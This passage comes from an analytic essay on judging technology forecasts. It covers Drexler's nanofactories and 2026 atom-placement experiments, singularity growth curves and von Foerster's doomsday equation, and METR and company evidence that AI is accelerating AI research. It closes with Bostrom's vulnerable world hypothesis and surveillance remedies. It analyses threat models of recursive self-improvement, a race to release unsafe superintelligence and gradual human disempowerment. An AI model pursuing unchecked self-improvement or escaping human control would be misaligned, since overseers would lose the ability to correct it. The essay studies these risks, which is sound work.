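Drexler made his most careful case in *Nanosystems* (1992). It describes factories, some small enough to fit on a desk, in which tiny mechanisms carry reactive molecules to chosen places and press them together. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he says that a device moving parts spaced a nanometre apart at 10 centimetres a second could perform about 100 million reactions a second. *Nanosystems* claims that a factory could assemble a kilogram of products in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so at one atom per reaction this would take about 50 trillion devices working in parallel. People could not make that many one by one, so the plan depends on factories that can produce the parts of other factories.

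The best-known objections came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, summarises them as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". Smalley argued that there is no room around a reaction for all the atoms needed to control it, and that an atom would stick to the tool carrying it. Drexler replied that about three atoms could control the reaction, where Smalley had assumed about ten, and that experimenters had already placed single atoms. Drexler also complained that he had never proposed the "universal assembler", able to make anything, that Smalley was attacking.

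Rintamaki, an enthusiast who planned experiments of his own, thinks Drexler won. Drexler probably did win on the narrow question, because Smalley had claimed that something was impossible, and a single working case refutes such a claim. But getting one reaction to work is still far from building a working factory. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed *Nanosystems* and found, in words Drexler quotes, that speeds and error rates "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". Drexler welcomed the report as a return to realism, but the committee had mainly asked for experiments.

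### Placing atoms in 2026

Researchers have now done some of those experiments. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports work at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which is funded by the Canadian government and a banknote printer. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a surface. The Ottawa team reversed this arrangement. Tall molecules standing on silicon serve as the needles and carry the atoms to be placed, and the team builds on a flat silicon chip held above them. Working at four degrees above absolute zero, the team lowers the chip towards one molecule in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. When a pair of carbon atoms bonds to the chip, the team draws the chip back, and the pair usually breaks away from the molecule and stays at the intended spot on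 the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team drew an X from nine pairs of atoms and joined new pairs to existing ones to make chains of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side took four steps, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole sequence works about 70% of the time. If each placement succeeds 93% of the time, a hundred in a row would all succeed about once in a thousand tries.

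The "sticky fingers" problem proved real, though designers can work on it. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecular tool on bare silicon, and it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The team then replaced a germanium atom in the tool with carbon to make it hold on more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 recorded attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero. The bond energies had suggested this change, so here at least the researchers had the kind of theory Evans asks for.

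Rintamaki lists five milestones: a mechanically driven reaction, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. The Ottawa team has reached the first and begun on the second. Automation may speed up such work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that positions individual molecules. But nobody has built the motor, the assembler or a nanofactory. Drexler was right in 2015 not to expect a nanofactory within ten years.

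Richard Jones, a physicist and sceptic who accepts part of the vision, writes in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that machines that work at the scale of single molecules are certainly possible, since living cells are full of them. But cells are wet and flexible, while the mature factory Drexler proposes is dry and stiff, so biology supports the general idea more than his particular design. Open Philanthropy, a funder that looked into the risks, found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive.

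### From physics to politics

Robin Hanson, the economist who had organised the debate on Vinge's essay, accepts Drexler's physics but rejects most of his social forecasts. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, he says that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, but that the book does not show how fast progress will be. The physics is compatible with a few more centuries of growth at today's rate, or with millennia of much slower growth. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way to the technology in the 27 years since Drexler's first book. At a steady pace, that leaves about 60 to 240 years, which Hanson rounded to one to three centuries. A reader objected that machine intelligence could shorten this considerably.

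Drexler's political forecasts depend on the change being sudden. He fears a large military imbalance if one state gets the technology first and scales it up within months. Hanson replied that a mature technology can work quickly even if it developed slowly. Jets can circle the world in a day or two, but that did not allow the first industrial nation to conquer the world.

The case for a sudden final stage is stronger than Hanson allows. *Nanosystems* describes production systems that could double themselves in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, one kilogram of factory would become a million tonnes after thirty doublings, or three and a half days. Limits on energy, raw materials and factory sites would slow this a great deal, and rival states would probably have seen cruder versions for years. Still, the argument gives some reason to expect the final stage to be fast once the last obstacles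 are gone, though no reason to expect it soon.

Drexler also hopes that abundance will reduce conflict, because nations will have little reason to fight over plentiful resources. Hanson answers that most economists have given up the idea that people stop wanting more once they have "enough", and that those with less energy or poorer designs would still feel poor beside their neighbours. Calculations about atoms cannot settle this dispute, and Drexler's knowledge of chemistry gives readers no special reason to trust his predictions about war.

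### Why the method fits AI less well

For the test claim, the human brain is strong evidence that the technology is possible. The brain uses about 20 watts and, with the body's help, does every kind of paid work that people do, so the laws of nature allow a physical system with these abilities. But birds flew long before people could build aeroplanes, and the brain's existence likewise does not show that people can build its equal by 2035.

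An exploratory engineer would next try to calculate what a particular design could do. This fails for AI because no accepted theory predicts a machine's abilities from its design. Developers choose a model's structure, data and computing power, and training then adjusts billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. Trends from earlier models help to estimate how well the next one will predict text, but nobody can tell from them whether it will be able to keep a firm's accounts for a year. Predicting AI's abilities is in this respect like weather forecasting, which *Theoretical Applied Science* excludes. In 2006 Drexler thought molecular manufacturing could proceed step by step from existing techniques, but wrote that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence still required new ideas. AI has since advanced much further than molecular manufacturing, although it has no equivalent of the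 rocket equation.

The lack of such a theory misleads sceptics as well as enthusiasts. Evans suggested that progress on self-driving cars might have stalled with the last 10% still to go, and that the rest might need something different. It was a reasonable guess, but he had no calculation like the one for the rocket belt, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Anyone who says that AI will never do a certain job is in Smalley's position, and one working system would prove them wrong.

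Evidence about AI therefore has to come from systems that people have built and tested, so measured progress matters more than it did for rockets. The tasks a system does reliably today set a lower bound on what machines can do. A failure is weaker evidence of what they can't do, since the same model may succeed with better tools or instructions.

Engineers can still settle some of the physical questions by calculation. For a robot that rewires old houses, they can work out whether the motors are strong enough, how long the battery will last and how much electricity a million such robots would use. But they would have to test the software to learn whether it could handle a wall that doesn't match the plans.

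## Checking how fast it could arrive and spread

Forecasters can't work out from physics when AI will be able to do most paid work, so they usually fit a curve to past progress and extend it. The date they get depends heavily on which curve they choose. Two curves can fit the same history almost equally well, even though one grows at a steady rate forever and the other reaches infinity on a definite date.

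### Growth with and without a singularity

One equation covers both cases:

dx/dt = k x^(1+a)

Here x is whatever is growing, t is time in years, k is the growth rate at the start and a is a fixed number. Dividing both sides by x gives a growth rate of k x^a. This rate stays constant if a is zero, rises as x rises if a is positive, and falls as x rises if a is negative.

Suppose x starts at 1 and k is 0.03, or 3% a year. With a = 0, growth is exponential, like savings at a fixed rate of interest, and x doubles about every 23 years. It becomes very large eventually but never infinite. For any other value of a, moving the x terms to one side and integrating gives

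x = (1 − akt)^(−1/a)

When a is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero and x becomes infinite at t = 1/(ak). With a = 1, this takes 33.3 years, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. With a = −0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, although x still grows without limit.

| a | x = 2 after | x = 4 after | x = 8 after | x becomes infinite after |
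|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 27.6 years | 66.7 years | 121.9 years | never |
| 0 | 23.1 years | 46.2 years | 69.3 years | never |
| 0.1 | 22.3 years | 43.2 years | 62.6 years | 333 years |
| 1 | 16.7 years | 25.0 years | 29.2 years | 33.3 years |

In the middle two rows, where a = 0 and a = 0.1, the first doublings come less than a year apart. A forecaster with rough historical data could not distinguish the two curves, even though only one of them has a singularity.

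No real quantity becomes infinite, so any curve with a positive *a* must fail before the date at which it would reach infinity. It may still hold long enough to change the world, so an assessor has to work out what would stop the growth and when.

The scale of a graph can also mislead. On an ordinary scale, every exponential curve bends upwards, and people often mistake the bend for the start of a singularity. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line, and only growth faster than exponential bends upwards.

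### What the exponent means for AI

For AI that improves AI, x can stand for software efficiency, meaning how much useful thinking a laboratory gets from a given set of chips. When x rises, the laboratory can run more AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds up research. But the laboratory has also already made some of the easier discoveries, which slows research down. The exponent a measures the balance between the two effects, and Good's intelligence explosion can happen only if a is positive.

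A modest error about how quickly ideas get harder to find can decide whether the forecast contains a singularity, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that doubling x doubles the amount of AI research labour, but research goes only 1.41 times as fast because the researchers have to wait for experiments to run. If the next improvement is 1.3 times as hard to find, the growth rate rises by about 9% with each doubling, a is about 0.12, and the forecast contains a singularity. If it is 1.6 times as hard, the growth rate falls by about 12%, a is about −0.18, and there is no singularity.

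### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to fit such a curve to history is *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which used 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to 1958. Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and attract predators. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans might be different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature and might grow faster. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, compares this with bacteria, which only double at a steady rate even with unlimited food.

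The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the growth equation above, this corresponds to an a of about 1.01, and the time the population needs to double is always about half the time left. The typical error was only 7%. As t approaches 2026.87, N goes to infinity.

The decimal falls in mid-November, and the paper's full title named Friday, 13 November 2026, the day and month of Heinz von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke. The original paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way, but its case for the curve is serious. By its calculations, Charlemagne could have used the curve to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

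The formula did well for decades. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion, and 5.6 billion for 1994, which is very close to the actual population. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was ahead of schedule at that halfway point. A historian Gibbs interviewed said the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. For the start of 2026 it gives about 205 billion people, roughly 25 times the real number.

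The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the totals did. The formula requires growth of about 1.5% a year in 1960 and 2.9% in 1993. Real growth was faster than the formula at first, peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1993. The extra people from the early years hid the slowdown, so anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the theory still worked long after the rising growth rate it depends on had begun to fall.

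That mechanism was a loop in which more people produced more technology, and more technology supported more people. The second half of the loop failed because parents had fewer children as countries grew richer and healthier, a possibility that Cohen says the model left out. Almost all the data came from before this change, so the model could fit two thousand years of history well without accounting for it.

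Von Foerster's paper made its forecast on the condition that growth continued as before, and its last page calls for families of "just a little above two children". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the disaster and thought society would find a way to control its numbers. The last page supports Rocha's reading, although von Foerster's paper also says that people can predict doomsday to within about ten years. Women now have between two and two and a half children on average worldwide, close to what the paper recommended. Most of the decline in family size came from parents' own choices, with less need for the taxes and laws the paper discussed. People who quote the doomsday date without the condition that growth continues make the mistake Nordmann described.

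Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could repair the broken loop. A company with money can buy chips and run more AIs as researchers, without waiting for people to have children and educate them. If so, the failure of the 1960 forecast is no evidence that a forecast about AI will fail too. It does show that the first thing to check is whether better AI speeds up AI research.

### Measuring progress at Anthropic

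METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 investigating this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It looked at internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff members. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

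METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures for the public part of the evidence, a composite score from many benchmarks. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

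METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

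Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate *a*. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sincere, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment.

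In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who saw only public models could attribute the change to a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Including the unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in a comment about METR's findings, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to explain it. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because that was when the same improvement in training reached it.

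If a new training method caused the change, progress should continue at the new, faster rate until the next such method. If AI is speeding up its own development, the rate should keep rising as the models improve. In the growth equation, the first case is a one-time increase in k and the second is a positive a. A single doubling of the rate fits both. METR saw evidence that outsiders have not, so its judgment deserves some weight, but the public data can't yet show which explanation is right.

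### From faster researchers to faster progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, calculates how much help researchers must be getting if that assessment is right. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total raises it from two units to four. Computing power still supplies one, so algorithms must supply three. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before.

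Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the labour needed to about ten times, because fast progress uses up easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast, which fits her estimate. But according to Brinsa, METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code twelve times as fast may also still have to wait for a training run to finish.

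Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her calculation, doubling the speed of progress takes about ten times the labour, so the acceleration may not compound. That depends on how quickly AI labour can grow to offset these diminishing returns. It can grow much faster than a human workforce, but Anthropic redacted METR's details on the likely bottlenecks.

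OpenAI tested its agents on individual research tasks, and they succeeded 46% of the time on two-to-four-hour tasks. That figure averages very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Even if agents could do 46% of all research work instantly, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.85 times as fast. It could go faster if people also used AI for their share.

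OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the company's use of its own agents in its work, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. The figures also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. The success rate understates the agents' improvement if researchers come to trust them with harder tasks, and overstates it if researchers learn to avoid tasks on which agents fail. In an earlier report from September 2026, also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

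In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a third kind of evidence. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how Anthropic's "pretraining loss" has fallen over time. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become much better at paid work while its loss hardly changed.

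Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders have usually overestimated the compute used in training. This matters for forecasts based on chip supply, because software can improve without more chips. It also affects Cotra's calculation, because if algorithms already supplied four fifths of progress, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate, which takes about five times the labour. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test algorithms and find better ones.

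The effects of better algorithms and more computing power are also hard to separate. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of what looks like better software may come from having more chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. He thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time. He is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data.

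Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. Once a model gets nearly every question on a test right, a better model cannot score much higher, so scores can level off even while progress continues.

Companies' public statements may lag behind what they know. Anthropic stated in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document described a speed-up of more than 2 as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Early in November, Anthropic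 wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress, and Cotra thought it had already done so. In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. An assessor who relies on published figures should allow for a delay of some months.

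### Ability and adoption

Even very rapid progress in the laboratory would show only that AI can do the work. Employers and governments would still have to adopt it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that they will adopt it slowly. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades.

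They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and spreading those products through society as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. A method that works in a laboratory may not be reliable enough to sell, and a reliable product is useful only after people have reorganised their work around it. Factories gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, and the whole process took about forty years.

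Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most delay where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool performed well in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had seemed accurate partly because it used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. After such failures hospitals demand more evidence, which takes time to collect even if the next model is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. A survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

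The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting chatbots very fast, even in cautious professions such as medicine. A doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without waiting for the hospital to buy anything. The group also argued that AI could transform AI research itself before it spread through the rest of the economy.

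The second point has held up well. AI laboratories can change how they work without asking a regulator, and they have. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, or about $600,000 over a working year, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000 a day. But adoption should be easiest in this industry. Its workers understand the tools, their products are software, and they can throw away a failed experiment, which a hospital or a court cannot do.

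Revenue gives a broader picture. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. Todd points out that the total is speeding up only because Anthropic, which has been growing tenfold a year, makes up more of it, while OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold. The rising rate therefore need not mean that growth is speeding itself up.

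For example, suppose one company has revenue of 90 that grows 3.5-fold each year, and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

Such growth also cannot continue for long, because sales of $100 billion growing tenfold a year would nearly equal the output of the world economy after three years. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption, since a few thousand programmers who run agents all day can bring in more than millions of people who ask a chatbot for recipes. Still, customers are paying several times more each year, which would be odd if AI were confined to trials and demonstrations. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for working hours in 2024 is therefore probably far too low for 2026, though revenue alone is not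 enough to calculate the new figure.

The test claim allows ten years between machines becoming able to do most paid work and the fall of a democracy. If adoption began in 2035 and took as long as the electrification of factories, it would finish around 2075, and the forecast would fail at this link. AI will probably spread faster, because it needs less new equipment than electric motors did, at least in offices, and firms are already adopting it for the tasks it can do now. But automating work such as rewiring houses and caring for patients also requires building robots and obtaining licences and insurance. The forecast might still come true if only the few institutions that matter most to a government's survival adopted AI, and averages for the whole economy would not reveal that adoption.

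### A checklist for extrapolated curves

1. Find out exactly what the curve measures. A benchmark score, a company's revenue and the share of working hours that machines take over can all rise at very different speeds.
2. Redraw it on a logarithmic scale, and see whether it still bends upwards.
3. Try other curves on the same data. If a steady exponential fits about as well as one with a singularity, the data give no reason to name a date.
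4. Identify the loop that is supposed to keep growth going and look for direct evidence on each part of it. In 1960 that would have meant looking at birth rates.
5. Compare growth rates with the forecast as well as totals, because totals can look right for decades after the rate has changed.
6. Check whether the mix has changed. A total can speed up when none of its parts do.
7. Extend the curve in both directions until it becomes absurd. Von Foerster's formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Then ask what would stop the curve first.
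8. Ask who holds the data, what they left out and whether they had a reason to.

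## Listing the ways a discovery could overwhelm a society

Even with a reliable date for machines that can do most paid work, an assessor would still need to work out how a democracy might fall afterwards. The usual explanation involves lost jobs and rulers who no longer need their citizens, but a war, a man-made epidemic or an emergency law passed in panic could also end a constitution. An assessor who considers only the most familiar danger will probably underestimate the chance of upheaval, while one who thinks up dangers while reading the evidence will tend to choose those in that week's news. Assessors can avoid both mistakes by listing the possible dangers before they read the evidence.

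A list that leaves out routes can greatly understate the total risk. Suppose there are seven independent routes, each with a 1% chance of bringing down at least one long-established democracy by 2045. The chance that at least one route does so is 1 − 0.99^7, or about 7%, but an assessor who considered only one route would put it at 1%. A list can also overstate the risk by counting the same danger twice, since an arms race and a surprise attack may be two stages of one war. The list should therefore explain how each route would work, not just name it.

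### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People cannot put a ball back because they cannot un-invent a technology.

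His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
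- People and governments have many different motives. Most are substantially self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

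Bostrom's threshold, the death of fifteen per cent of the world's population, is much too high for a political forecast. It would now mean about 1.2 billion deaths, and a constitution can fall without any. An assessor can borrow Bostrom's mechanisms, but has to ask how little damage from each would be enough to end constitutional government.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's main example of cheap mass destruction is "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics,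 physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of 8.2 billion, would destroy a city whatever the punishment. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual". The danger they pose depends on how easy the weapon is to make and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilisation probably would not last more than a few years. Even the small bomb could cause political upheaval, since a frightened parliament might accept permanent emergency rule after losing one city.

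Bostrom calls his second kind of vulnerability a "safe first strike", and it requires only a few powerful governments with ordinary motives. From the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could find all of the other's submarines, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would then have survived almost unharmed, and each government would have had a reason to attack simply because the other had one.

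Many small harms can also add up. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is in reality, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C. No single driver or factory does much damage, but each gains a little by continuing to emit. He suggests that a saving of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world's population to act this way. AI adoption could follow the same pattern if each firm gained by replacing its staff and the combined result was gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy and the state.

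Finally, a technology may carry a hidden danger. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the yield, but it did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. In 1942, Edward Teller had worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and fortunately they were correct.

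Bostrom illustrates a hidden danger with "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists put the chance of this close to zero, but their analysis could contain a mistake. He prefers this example to the atomic bomb project because the project's leaders might have accepted even a known 1% risk of igniting the atmosphere, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. If the danger were truly hidden, even a perfectly coordinated world would go ahead with the experiment.

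For AI, the remedy depends on whether developers recognize the danger. If they release a superintelligent system that they wrongly believe is safe, better testing might have saved them. If they suspect it is unsafe but release it because a rival is about to release something worse, more testing alone will not remove the pressure to release it. Bostrom groups a race to superintelligence with the safe first strike.

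### Remedies that would be upheavals

Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. He recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but he expects this mostly to gain time.

Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little against cheap weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilisation only if some minimum number of people used it, and that this number could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If 10,000 people are willing to use it, every version leads to disaster. Halving that group to 5,000 prevents disaster only for versions that need more than 5,000 users, about 7.5% of the total. Bostrom himself estimates that the risk would fall by 5 or 10%.

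Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance could give the world general protection. To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything they record to AI systems. If the AI detects suspicious activity, an officer watches the recording and can send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

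Global governance would have to stop states from using a black-ball technology and compel reluctant states to police their own citizens. A state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would, in Bostrom's terms, be a delinquent member of the international community. Under his hypothesis, a superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone could also fill this role.

Any of these measures would transform politics, but whether the change counted as upheaval would depend on how it came about. A country could adopt the freedom tag by constitutional amendment after years of debate. More probably, a government would impose it within weeks of an attack, under too much pressure to follow ordinary procedure. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few major cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters,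 that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. If a government kept such powers in defiance of its courts, the test claim could come true even if nobody had lost a job.

Bostrom admits that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a bad world government might never allow an alternative. He also notes that stronger control at home may make wars between states worse. He claims only that his hypothesis gives a reason for his remedies, one that gets stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, and not that they are desirable overall. His strongest argument is about timing. A surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery may give only days of warning, so he considers building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. But a later government could switch it on, and a system that can find any bomb-maker can also find anyone organising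 an opposition party.

### A friendly world and a map of the urn

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range. He held the friendly view for most of his life, and thinks many technologists assume it without arguing for it.

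Nielsen imagines a planet to show how a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants may never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and a chemist who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could set fire to the landscape. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, so the planet is only an illustration.

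Chance tries only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, while a chemist who understands magnesium can go straight to a dangerous one. So the fact that an easy catastrophe hasn't already happened by accident doesn't show that one is impossible.

The planet doesn't show that our own world is vulnerable. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual sense, because it covers all possible future technologies, and even if a catastrophe happened, that would not prove it had been nearly inevitable. He also points out that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. A new germ does less harm where people are immune to it, and a fire does less where buildings resist it and firefighters are ready. This weakens the comparison with an urn, since a society can partly change the colour of a ball after drawing it. It also means that societies have remedies besides surveillance,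 such as vaccines and air filters.

Where surveillance is necessary, Nielsen hopes for a "provably beneficial" kind that would detect catastrophic plots while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He takes some encouragement from Apple, which knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens but seems to have done people little harm. However, Apple has competitors and must obey courts. A government with a monopoly on surveillance might face neither constraint, and Nielsen does not yet have a design that would prevent this.

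In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that technologies build on one another, so invention is not a random draw. He wants researchers to map technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and identify the catastrophic ones before anyone invents them. He compares such a map to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who cannot describe every part but knows what each group of parts does and which tend to fail. Exploratory engineering would supply some of the map.

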